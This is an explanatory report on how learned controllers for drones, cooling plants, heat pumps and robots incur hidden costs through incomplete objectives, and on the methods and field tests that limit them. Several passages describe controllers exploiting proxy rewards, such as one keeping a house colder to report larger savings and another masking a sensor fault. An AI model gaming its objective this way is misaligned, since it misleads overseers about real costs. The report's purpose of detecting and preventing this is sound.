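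The first AUP tests used grids with a few dozen states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that preserving the ability to pursue randomly chosen goals was enough to avoid unspecified side effects in those grids. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die according to their neighbours. The player earns points for making grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the player has disturbed them. The team used a single extra goal, from a network that compressed pictures of the game into one number. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without the penalty.

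| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, few green cells nearby | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey cells, many green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method, which penalized any difference from the starting grid, reduced side effects more than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the player changed it. In the last task, it usually stopped the controller from earning any reward. Most physical plants resemble the last task, because temperatures drift and traffic moves whatever the controller does.

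The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, needs to be chosen carefully. Turner and colleagues normally raised it to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the controller became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. Using four or eight extra goals gave worse results than using one, although more goals had helped on the small grids. The team could not explain why.

Tests of AUP on physical machines are hard to find. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method derived from AUP that adjusts $\lambda$ according to observed harm, but tested it on coding tasks and text games.

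### Wear, energy and other people's losses

AUP would probably do little about most of the costs on the car's list. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) counts wasted energy and a shortened working life as side effects, giving the example of a crop-spraying drone that makes detours or returns to fields it has already treated. But SafeLife scores only changes to cells on the grid, so good results in SafeLife are weak evidence about costs to motors.

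The values $Q_i$ depend on what the simulator models. If the simulator has no battery, draining the battery can't change any of them. Even if it has one, discounting hides slow effects, as it does in ordinary training. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.97 and fifty commands a second, a loss two seconds away has only about 5 per cent of its full weight, and drawing too much current hardly affects what a drone can do in two seconds.

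A designer could choose an extra goal that depends on endurance, such as flying ten kilometres, and raise the discount factor, but a designer who does that has already thought of energy and could penalise its use directly. The formula would also penalise the drone for recharging, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses.

The designer must also decide what "doing nothing" means. It could mean standing idle for a battery, or leaving the settings alone for a cooling plant. But a drone that does nothing falls, so AUP would penalise staying in the air. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no do-nothing action. One solution is to use the existing controller's command as the default.

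*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP also protects only the controller's own options. A self-driving car that stops on a motorway ramp can still go anywhere later, but the drivers behind it are stuck. AUP is better suited to preventing sudden, lasting damage to something the controller might need again.

### Learning from people's complaints

People can often recognise a harm when they see it, even if nobody listed it beforehand. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use this to learn the missing penalty after a machine is at work. The machine collects reports of harm, and a statistical model learns from them which situations and actions lead to harm, so that it can predict harm in situations nobody has reported on. The machine then works out a new policy that reduces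 the predicted harm while keeping the loss on the main task within a limit, called the slack.

The program can calculate how much slack it needs to avoid the harm completely. It finds the best policy for the main task, then removes every action known to cause harm and solves the problem again. The difference between the two scores is the slack required. If no solution remains, the harm is unavoidable, and the user has to decide how much performance to give up to reduce it.

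In one of their simulations, a car splashes water when it drives through puddles at high speed. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Suppose a route has 20 moves, four of them through puddles. Ignoring discounting, driving fast throughout costs 20 and slowing down for every puddle costs 24, so avoiding all splashes requires a slack of 4. The penalty is 10 for splashing a pedestrian and 5 for any other splash. If pedestrians are standing near two of the puddles and the owner accepts a slack of only 2, the best policy slows down for those two, which cuts the total penalty from 30 to 10.

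The program uses all the slack it is given, even when the benefit is small. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, raising the slack from 25 to 50 per cent of the task's value removes a penalty of only 3. A designer should therefore compare a few slack settings before choosing one.

The form of the feedback people give affects what the machine learns. On simulated driving and box-pushing tasks, the machine needed the fewest samples when it learned from corrections, in which a person watches it, stops it when it does something unacceptable and shows it a better action. This takes constant supervision, and the program assumes that every action except the one shown is harmful. Asking people to approve or reject randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced harm after 500 questions, provided they rejected mild harms as well as severe ones. Demonstrations of the whole task were less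 reliable because they don't cover situations the demonstrator never entered.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, try to save people's time by choosing which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request. They combine the task reward and the learned penalty with fixed weights, which removes the explicit limit on how much the main task may suffer. They tested the method in simulation, with feedback that was always accurate.

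The main weakness of both methods is that they assume harm appears immediately after the action that causes it. That is reasonable for a splash or a frightening swerve, but not for brake wear. A mechanic who finds worn brake pads six months later can't tell which of the car's million braking commands caused the damage.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also restrict the method to harms that are undesirable but not dangerous, which is why the main task can come first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order. The controller must treat the affected person acceptably and can pursue its own objective only within that constraint. This order makes more sense where a single mistake could injure someone.

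A simulator can sometimes replace the person who reports harm. *OopsieVerse* (2026) studies robots that handle household objects and penalises them in proportion to any damage they cause. On a plate-placing task, a robot trained from scratch with this penalty finished safely more than 80 per cent of the time, while one trained without it almost never did. The robot's designer has to name damage in general as a cost but doesn't have to list every object that could break, though the simulator's makers still have to model how each one breaks.

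### Staying close to a trusted controller

A new controller that behaves like the old one should also keep most of the savings that nobody asked the old one to make. The designer can encourage this by training on

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $J$ is the usual objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the trusted controller, known as the reference policy, and $D$ measures how much the new policy $\pi$ differs from it.

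$D$ can compare either the commands or the situations they lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues found that comparing situations often works better, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used those results in their own tests. This is probably because small differences in commands can add up. A car that brakes slightly harder than a person would at each moment may come to a stop on the ramp, which human drivers almost never do.

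The penalty applies equally to good and bad departures from the reference policy, so a poor reference makes it harder for the new policy to improve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built references from a few expert demonstrations or from real pandemic policies. No version of the penalty they tried worked well with these references, because the references were not good enough.

Another option is to keep the old controller and add exceptions to it. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) does this for humanoid robots that have to recover from pushes. The method accepts a new recovery skill only if the robot can still repeat its earlier successful runs. The guarantee covers only the runs in memory, and that memory grows with every skill.

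#### Choosing at random among good plans

A quantilizer limits the optimisation itself. As Cross and colleagues describe the idea, which Taylor proposed in 2016, it selects an action from the top fraction $q$ of those available instead of always taking the best. If it chooses at random from the best tenth of the plans that a reference policy might produce, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before. For any cost $c$ that can't be negative, this gives

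$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c]$$

The bound holds whether or not anyone has thought of the cost.

A railway example from Cross and colleagues shows how quantilizing helps. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, and one of the four possible settings makes them crash. The program assigns the other three settings the same values people do, but wrongly assigns the crash the highest value. Full optimisation causes a crash every time. A quantilizer with $q = 1/2$ chooses at random between the crash and the setting people like best, so it causes a crash half the time.

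That is still terrible, but the risk falls as the number of options grows. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings. If the program makes this mistake about only one of them, choosing at random from the best tenth causes a crash about 1 per cent of the time, while full optimisation still causes one every time.

The bound is much less useful for everyday costs. The Boston drone drew 8.07 A with its PID controller, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could average 80 A without breaking the bound. Neuroflight drew 2.8 times as much current as PID, which the bound would allow for any $q$ below about 0.35. The bound also loosens if the quantilizer chooses anew at every step. With $q = 0.1$, the factor can grow from 10 for one command to 100 for two in a row. The quantilizer should therefore choose among complete plans or finished controllers. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers on theoretical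 grounds, but a designer would still need to test one on the machine.

#### Stopping early

Stopping training before it reaches the best score can also limit hidden costs. In the one-number plant, this saves effort only if training starts with a low gain and raises it, because gains above 1 waste effort. This is a reason to start with a gentle controller.

Neth warns that "chill optimization", the strategy of stopping when things get worse, might not improve on the starting point, because true utility may fall from the first step. It at least prevents the long decline that would follow if optimization continued.

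### Repairing a reward by comparing runs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the reference policy differently. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, doesn't keep the new controller close to the old one. It shows people a run from each and asks which they prefer, then uses the answers to learn a correction $g$ to the designer's reward:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

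where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. The program trains a new controller on the corrected reward, collects more comparisons and repeats the process.

Many different corrections to the reward can fit a single preference. If people prefer ordinary merging to a blocked ramp, the program could add points for merging or deduct them for blocking. The method favours deductions, and it discourages changes to the reward for runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. When the researchers removed these two rules, performance became worse and less stable in all four simulated environments.

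Three of the environments were the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks that Pan and colleagues used, and the fourth was a small grid world about watering tomatoes. The researchers rescaled the true rewards so that the reference policy scored 0 and a controller trained on the true reward scored 1. Controllers trained on the repaired rewards scored above 0 in all four environments. After only two corrections, the repair method was well ahead of every alternative in three environments and tied with learning a reward from scratch in traffic. Each method had only three training runs, but the repair method's lead over each alternative was statistically significant at some stage in every environment except traffic.

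The reference doesn't need to be good, because its runs are used only for contrast. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that, under strict assumptions including error-free preferences, the controller is at least as good as the reference once further corrections no longer change it.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work with human judges, because a program generated the preferences from the true reward. The simulated judges therefore took every relevant cost into account, with some random error. A run in the glucose task has 5,760 steps, or 20 days at five minutes a step. A doctor comparing two such records might spot dangerous glucose levels but would overlook what the insulin cost unless the records included it. The repaired reward can also fail under further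 optimisation, as in the glucose task, where longer training on it eventually made the controller worse.

### Revising the objective as harm appears

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what repeatedly revising the proxy could achieve in principle. They used the same model in which a fixed, incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. They assumed that the compactness condition holds, that utility is smooth and concave (each extra unit of an attribute adds no more value than the last), and that the resource cost is smooth and convex (each extra unit uses at least as many resources as the last).

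The paper's simplest remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the restriction may leave no room for improvement. In the recommender example, the starting state already uses all the available attention, so a robot that can't change diversity or well-being can't improve anything, and true utility stays at 16 when 20 is possible.

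Another remedy is to let the robot trade away omitted attributes but update the proxy over time. The proxy has to contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources. If the robot wastes nothing, increasing such a proxy also increases utility, as long as the world stays close to its state when the proxy was chosen. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s$ is $1/(2s)$. Revenue and engagement quality start at 1, so their sensitivity is 0.5, while the other two attributes start at 7, so theirs is 0.07. The designer's original proxy therefore worked at first, but it stopped working when all four attributes reached 5 and their sensitivities became equal.

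Someone has to notice that moment, so the guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often people review it. The Boston drone teams could revise their rewards because hot motors were obvious within a flight, but a motor winding can burn out before anyone can retrain the network.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all other attributes fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this process converges to the best possible state. In the recommender example, convergence takes two rounds.

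| Round | In the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth's main objection is that the second round puts well-being into the proxy, although the designer originally left it out because it was extremely hard to measure. If the proxy may need any attribute at some point, the designer has to be able to measure all of them, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring true utility. Holding an attribute constant is difficult without measuring it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves expect this to remain hard.

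The objection refutes the promise of reaching the best state. It matters less for modest improvements, and Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. For example, an engineer may be able to borrow a wear sensor for a month, find that the valves are wearing too fast, and add a term for valve movements without knowing the sensitivity of anything else.

### What the designer has to observe

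None of these methods works without information about the harm, but the information they need differs.

| Method | What the designer needs | Harm it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty (AUP) | A model in which the harm changes what the machine can do soon afterwards, and a safe default action | Slow wear, energy bills, other people's losses |
| Penalty learned from reports | People who see the harm as soon as it happens | Heat, ageing, anything out of sight |
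| Staying near a reference policy | A controller whose side effects are already tolerable | Costs the old controller also has |
| Quantilizer | A reference policy that rarely causes serious harm | Moderate increases in everyday costs |
| Early stopping | A sign that things are getting worse | Harm that appears late |
| Reward repair | People who can tell which of two complete runs is better | Costs that don't show in the recording |
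| Revising the proxy | Knowledge of which omitted attributes matter most at present | Attributes nobody can measure |

For a machine that already works, staying close to the existing controller is probably the best place to start. It is the only method in the table that can limit a steady, invisible cost such as bearing wear without anyone measuring or modelling it, because years of service have shown that the old controller's wear is tolerable. How well this works depends on what $D$ compares. A policy can keep a drone on the same path as its PID controller while sending the motors much rougher commands, so to limit motor wear, $D$ has to compare the commands too.

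## Testing before deployment and monitoring in service

Some hidden costs appear only when the finished controller runs real hardware, however carefully the designer chose the objective. The best standard for judging them is the controller already in use, because its owner knows what it uses up. The designer runs both controllers on the same task, adjusts them until they do equally well on the stated objective, and then compares everything else they can record.

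More sites will need such a test now that plants can buy learned control ready-made. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of CENTUM, a control system for industrial plants, that supports AI control. It went on sale on 19 November 2026.

### Giving both controllers the same task

A controller partly creates the conditions it works in, which makes it harder to test fairly. On a wind turbine, for example, the pitch system adjusts each blade's angle to the wind. If it responds slowly, the turbine's speed changes, and so do the next command and the force on the blade. *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026) therefore simulated the whole turbine with each controller and recorded the commands and forces. It then replayed each controller's commands on a full-size pitch system from a 3-megawatt turbine, while an extra hydraulic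 cylinder pushed back with the force recorded for that controller.

One test run per controller is rarely enough. In *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients* (2026), a controller moved a throttle valve through the same test ten times, and its objective value, which the tuning was meant to reduce, varied by 19 per cent (one standard deviation). Friction caused the variation by letting the valve rest at the same angle under quite different motor commands. If two controllers varied this much, ten runs of each would leave a standard error of 8.5 per cent on the difference between them, so a real difference of 10 per cent could easily be missed. Reducing the standard error to 5 per cent would take about 29 runs of each. A second valve of the same kind behaved differently under the same protocol, so a good result on one valve doesn't guarantee the same on another.

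Conventional controllers need this testing too. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) reports that engineers destroyed several motor drivers while tuning a PID controller and another standard design on a platform that steers a thruster. The drivers failed because the commands stayed at their limits for too long.

### Matching them on the objective

If a new controller tracks better and also uses more power, the designer can't tell whether the extra power was needed for the accuracy or was wasted. The comparison is clear when both controllers track equally well. In the one-number plant, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 leave the same error, so the 49 per cent extra effort at 1.1 is waste. On a real machine, the designer can usually weaken the more accurate controller until the errors match, then compare how much power each uses.

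Where nobody can adjust the controllers, as in a house where people are living, the analyst can correct for the difference afterwards. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, did this for a heat pump in Indiana. They tested a learned controller and a model predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the house, for about a month each. For comparison they used days when the thermostat simply followed the occupants' settings. They modelled each day's electricity use as

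$$E \approx \beta\,(x - x_0)$$

where $x$ is a temperature, $x_0$ is the same for all three controllers and $\beta$ is fitted separately to each. The saving is then one minus the ratio of the two values of $\beta$. With the outdoor temperature as $x$, the learned controller saved 20.9 per cent. But it had also kept the house colder. When Mulayim and colleagues used the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature instead, which removes the benefit of a colder house, the saving fell to 8.0 per cent.

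| | Thermostat alone | Model predictive | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature (°C) | 19.9 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Saving, corrected for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving, corrected for weather and indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

More than half of the learned controller's apparent saving came from giving the occupants less heat. Correcting for this moved the controller from first place to second, although the difference between the two advanced controllers was not statistically significant before or after the correction. The remaining 8 per cent saving is a little uncertain because the learned controller ran in early 2025 and the comparison days came from the winter of 2022–23, and other things in the house may have changed in between.

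The occupants reported discomfort three times while the learned controller was running. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour. Checking a temperature log would not have revealed those two problems, so a test that affects people should include a way for them to complain.

### Comparing the commands, and the worst part

The spectrum of the commands shows how much of their movement is slow and how much is fast. For $N$ commands $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ logged at equal intervals, the size of the oscillation that completes $k$ cycles during the recording is

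$$A_k = \frac{2}{N}\left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} a_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}\right|$$

Two invented valve controllers show why the size of the movement isn't enough.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Swing either side of the average | 10% | 1% |
| Time per cycle | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Reversals per hour | 12 | 720 |
| Total travel per hour, in full strokes | 2.4 | 14.4 |

B moves the valve six times as far in an hour as A does and reverses it sixty times as often, but it looks calmer on a chart of valve position because each swing is a tenth as large. Multiplying each $A_k$ by its frequency before adding them up gives B a score six times as high as A's. The roughness figures for the Boston drone come from a sum of this kind. If the room takes minutes to respond, B's ten-second oscillation can't be improving the temperature and is probably wasted.

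An oscillation shows up in a log only with at least two readings per cycle, so a building system that stores one reading every five minutes can't reveal cycles shorter than ten minutes. Logging every second is worthwhile during a test, even if the site can't store that much data all year.

An average across parts can also hide a problem in one of them. If eleven valves still reverse 100 times a day and the twelfth now reverses 220 times, the average has risen by only 10 per cent, but the twelfth valve will wear out in less than half the usual time. The designer should therefore check the worst part as well as the average. When there are many parts, one will often look bad by chance. A check with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will flag about five of 100 healthy valves, so the designer should repeat the run before blaming the controller for a flagged valve.

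### What simulation can't show

A simulator can show only the losses its makers included, and a close match with reality on performance is little evidence about the others. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues give one of the clearest examples in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained a policy in simulation to play one-against-one football, then ran it directly on real 51-centimetre humanoid robots. It walked nearly three times as fast as the manufacturer's scripted controller and turned four times as fast. Its performance carried over well, and it walked at 0.51 metres per second in simulation and 0.57 on the real robot.

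A team at Google DeepMind found that vigorous gaits and kicks often broke the knee gears of its football-playing robots because of the impact of the foot on the ground or the ball. The team added a penalty for knee torque peaks above 5 newton-metres, multiplied by how long each peak lasted. They had estimated that the motor itself could produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, so the penalty targeted impacts. Policies trained with this penalty and a reward for staying upright rarely broke knee gears and still played well.

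The simulator could always calculate those torques, but nothing in it could break. Training therefore did not reward soft landings until the team saw the broken gears and added the penalty.

The robots' hip joints worked loose and their position sensors lost calibration, so performance degraded quickly and the robots needed regular maintenance. The simulated motors always produced the requested torque, but the real ones weakened as the battery drained. The policy was so sensitive to this that the robots could play for only 5 to 10 minutes per charge. The published comparison with the scripted controller covers speeds and times, but not breakages or energy. A matched test would have made both controllers walk at the scripted controller's speed of 0.20 metres per second and compared their current and knee torque.

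A simulator built from a site's own records can be wrong in a less obvious way. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built one for a hotel's cooling valves that worked by looking up similar moments in the logs. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell when the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot, and on some units the simulator reproduced that pattern instead of the effect of opening a valve. Ali and colleagues patched the simulator and later abandoned it. Their newer controller learns only from recorded operation.

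#### Running in shadow

Between simulation and live control, a site can run the new controller in shadow, where it receives live readings and issues commands that the system logs but doesn't carry out. Since 19 September 2026, Ali and colleagues have done this with 104 units in one hotel. Before the controller had moved any valves, they soon saw that its commands for fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms, jumped between nearly shut and nearly fully open. The controller had never trained on units of that type. Without filtering, such commands could cause a great deal of wear on a real valve.

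Shadow running can't measure a new controller's effect on energy, comfort or wear, because the old controller is still running the equipment. The new controller's commands may also differ from those it would give in live control. For example, it may keep commanding more cooling because its commands have no effect, whereas in live control the room would cool and the commands would stop.

### The live cooling trials

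*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence from live control. It describes two trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, one at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In each trial, a learned controller ran the chiller plant, which makes cold water for the air conditioning. Every five minutes it chose twelve settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of chillers in use.

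For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. This gave them similar weather and similar mixes of weekdays and weekends. It also limited the effect of slow changes, such as dirt building up in a chiller, which would have distorted a comparison between one season and the next. The team discarded the two hours after each handover so that neither controller benefited from cold water the other had left behind. They then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, and compared only hours in the same group. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The savings were smallest in hot weather with heavy loads, when the equipment was near full capacity and there were few alternative ways to run it.

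The operators imposed 59 constraints on the commands and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Nobody had written such a list before. Some constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted command, and the old controller turned out to break others. At least two would have protected the machinery. One stopped chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Another balanced running time across the chillers over several weeks. The learned controller could not plan that far ahead, so the team let the existing system decide the order in which chillers started.

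The published results cover energy use and how often each controller broke the constraints on readings, but not chiller starts, running hours per machine, repairs or maintenance costs. The plant recorded whether equipment was on or off, so the team could probably have counted the starts. The count would have been useful because part of the saving came from shifting work between machines. The learned controller ran the cooling towers harder to make colder water so that the chillers could run more efficiently. This reduced total power, but it is unknown whether it also wore out the tower fans sooner.

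The two controllers ran the same fans on alternate days, so if a bearing failed, nobody could tell which controller had worn it out. To measure wear directly, a site needs separate groups of similar parts, each run by one controller for a year or more. A site with only one chiller plant can at least count starts and movements separately for each controller's days.

### More recent evidence

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) reports a much larger saving, 28 per cent, for a plant whose four chillers serve nine buildings at an Australian university. Over a two-month evaluation, the chillers' calculated use was 66.5 megawatt-hours under the learned controller and 92.4 under the existing rules. The study doesn't describe a live deployment. It calculates each chiller's power from a curve, which was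 fitted to past data for three chillers and taken from the specification for the fourth.

The chillers' average efficiency, the cooling produced per unit of electricity, rose from 8.03 to 8.81, which alone would cut electricity use by about 9 per cent. Most of the rest of the 28 per cent reduction presumably came from producing roughly a fifth less cooling, since Musgrave and colleagues also credit a closer match between supply and demand. Producing less cooling is a real saving if the old rules were overcooling the water, but if the calculation underestimates what the buildings need, some rooms would have been too warm. A live test that recorded room temperatures could show which happened.

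The learned controller's reward includes a mild penalty for frequent chiller switching, but the study has no data on wear. The controller ran chillers below their minimum load, a fifth of capacity, more often than the old rules did. These episodes were short and happened when little cooling was needed.

As of 2026, field trials of learned cooling that measure wear are hard to find. The hotel controller has no results from live operation, and its planned pilot will alternate controllers by day, which suits measuring energy use better than measuring wear. For data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. Buyers who want to know how a learned controller affects valves over five years will mostly have to collect the data themselves.

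### Why the cost can continue for years

Suppose a site has 100 of the \$20,000 valves from the earlier example, each lasting ten years, so about ten fail each year. A new controller cuts the annual cooling bill from \$400,000 to \$360,000 but halves the valves' life. The ten extra replacements cost \$200,000 a year, five times the saving. The saving appears in the energy manager's budget and the replacements in the maintenance manager's, so the controller stays in use if nobody compares the two.

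A pilot can also be long enough to measure the energy saving but too short to reveal early equipment failures. Ali and colleagues calculate that about four weeks is enough to measure a 10 per cent saving to within half its size, at 68 per cent confidence. A pilot planned around that figure will end, and its engineers will move on to other work, before the first valve fails early.

When a valve does fail, it looks like any other failed valve. The technician writes "seized, replaced" on the work order, which has no field for which controller was running the valve. A learned controller can also make faults harder to see by working around them. At one of the DeepMind sites, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, and the controller learned to set that chiller 2 °F higher to compensate. This saved energy, but operators have less reason to look for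 a fault when the controller compensates for it.

### How many failures it takes to notice

Even a maintenance manager who suspects the controller has to tell a real increase from bad luck. If valves fail independently at a steady rate, with $m$ failures expected in a period, the chance of seeing at least $n$ is

$$P(X \ge n) = 1 - e^{-m}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{m^k}{k!}$$

At a site with 100 valves and an average of ten failures a year, an alarm set at 16 failures has a 5 per cent chance of going off in a year when the failure rate hasn't changed. If the rate has doubled to 20 a year, that chance is 84 per cent. A site with 10 valves averages one failure a year. An alarm set at four failures there has a 2 per cent chance of going off in a year if the rate hasn't changed, but only a 14 per cent chance if it has doubled.

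| Valves | Period | Failures expected | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubling caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 months | 2.5 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 6 months | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 100 | 1 year | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 10 | 10 years | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

A three-month trial, as at the two DeepMind sites, would probably miss a doubling in valve failures even with 100 valves. The small site could lower its alarm to three failures, which would catch a doubling 32 per cent of the time, with an 8 per cent false-alarm rate. Otherwise it needs ten years to do as well as the large site does in one, and by then it will have replaced every valve about twice. Ten small sites with the same controller would do much better by pooling their counts. A supplier who sells the controller to all of them is in the best position to do that, but may be reluctant to.

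The calculation assumes valves of mixed ages. If a site fitted all its valves new on the day the controller started, and the controller halves their life from ten years to five, there may be hardly any failures for almost five years and then many at once. Failures may also rise simply because the valves are old. Keeping some valves of the same age under the previous controller would separate the effect of age from that of the new controller, although a difference takes longer to detect in smaller groups.

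### Counting movements instead

Counting valve reversals, which cause the wear, reveals a problem much sooner than waiting for valves to fail. Suppose a valve normally reverses 200 times a day, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 40. If a new controller doubles that to 400, the first full day is five standard deviations above normal. Even a 20 per cent increase would stand out after a week or two, or somewhat later if unusual weather lasts several days. The site with 10 valves can do this as easily as the site with 100. At the larger site, stopping a doubling in the first week would save most of the \$200,000 that the extra valves would cost in a year.

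A test of a few minutes can be long enough if the process moves quickly. *A Modular State-Machine Based Event PID Controller* (2026) describes a conventional controller that holds its command still while the flow through a pipe is close to target. In a test of just over six minutes on a real control valve, the command moved by about 1 per cent a minute while holding, roughly a twentieth as much as it moved without that feature.

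If the manufacturer gives a rated number of movements, the count can also be converted into years of life. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) uses a figure of about 150,000 starts for a heat pump's compressor, which costs about €2,000 to replace. A compressor that starts once an hour would reach that number in 17 years, and one that starts four times an hour would reach it in just over four. The owner can measure the hourly rate in an afternoon. Running hours should be checked along with the count, because a controller can bring the number of starts to zero by never switching the compressor off.

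A count of reversals can miss other causes of wear, such as water flowing fast through a small opening, so the site should also keep counting failures. Technicians should record the controller version and the cause of failure on each work order. If failures increase while reversals stay flat, the reversal count is a poor proxy for wear.

### Rules for reverting to the old controller

The site should write down its rules for stopping the new controller before starting it, because once it is running, people will find reasons to extend the trial. In the DeepMind trials, the plant automatically went back to Trane's controller if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command. The DeepMind team and Trane could each also switch the learned controller off by hand if they disliked its recommendations. After a manual shutoff, Trane had to turn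 it back on manually.

The hotel system also has an automatic rule. It promotes a unit from shadow to live control only after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40 per cent, and demotes it if the measured rate reaches 60 per cent. The gap prevents a unit from switching back and forth. Sixty per cent is a very lenient limit, and neither threshold is based on valve movement, but other parts of the system do restrict movement. Each command can differ by at most 10 percentage points from the last one carried out, whichever controller issued it, so a handover can't cause a sudden large change in a valve's position. A new position also has to be held for three five-minute steps, which allows at most 96 moves a day. At that rate, a valve rated for a million movements would last 28 years, even if the controller had learned badly.

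For the site with 100 valves, a reasonable set of rules might be:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A temperature or pressure passes its limit by more than the agreed margin | Revert at once, automatically |
| Sensor readings stop, or the controller gives no valid command | Revert at once, automatically |
| A valve's reversals average 1.5 times normal over three days | Return that valve to the old controller and look for the cause |
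| Occupants complain while the readings look normal | A person reviews the case within a day |
| 16 valves fail within a year | Return the whole site to the old controller and inspect the failed valves |

With the figures used earlier, chance alone would almost never push a valve over the reversal limit, even among 100 valves. The site can lower the limit if it finds too little to investigate.

Reverting to the old controller works only if that controller still works. A site that alternates between the two controllers from day to day tests the old one constantly, but a site that changed controllers two years ago may find that someone has since replaced a sensor the old one relied on. Running the old controller for one day a month would reveal this and provide fresh data for comparison. Some machines can't change controllers at an arbitrary moment. A walking robot in mid-stride needs to reach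 a stable stance first, and the designer has to test that manoeuvre too.

Retraining complicates both testing and monitoring. The DeepMind controller retrained every day and the hotel's newer one is designed to learn every night, so the controller that passed a test in March isn't the one running in June. Ali and colleagues store each day's estimated energy saving with the version of the model that estimates it. Work orders and movement counts should likewise be stored with the version of the controller in use at the time. A large change in the controller's behaviour should trigger a new matched test. The hotel project has set limits in advance for its trial of nightly learning, including a median difference of no more than 5 percentage points from the original controller's commands.

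### Who needs to see the figures

The maintenance manager needs the movement counts every week, because the maintenance department pays for the worn parts and can check the counts against what technicians find. The operator on duty needs the same counts and the authority to switch the controller off without asking the people who built it. The designer needs the work orders, since nobody else is likely to connect a series of seized valves with a change in the reward.

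The manager who decides whether to keep the controller should see the value of the electricity saved and the cost of the parts replaced on the same page. The energy figure should come from a meter and a baseline that the controller's makers can't adjust. Ali and colleagues follow this principle by using a separate model, fitted only to days under the old system, to estimate how much energy the building would have used. They count only energy, so they would need to add repairs to capture the \$200,000 of valves in the example.

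Losses to people outside the organisation, such as drivers held up behind a cautious car, don't appear in any budget. The site therefore needs a published address for complaints and someone to forward each one to the designer with the time and place of the incident, so that the designer can look up what the controller was doing.
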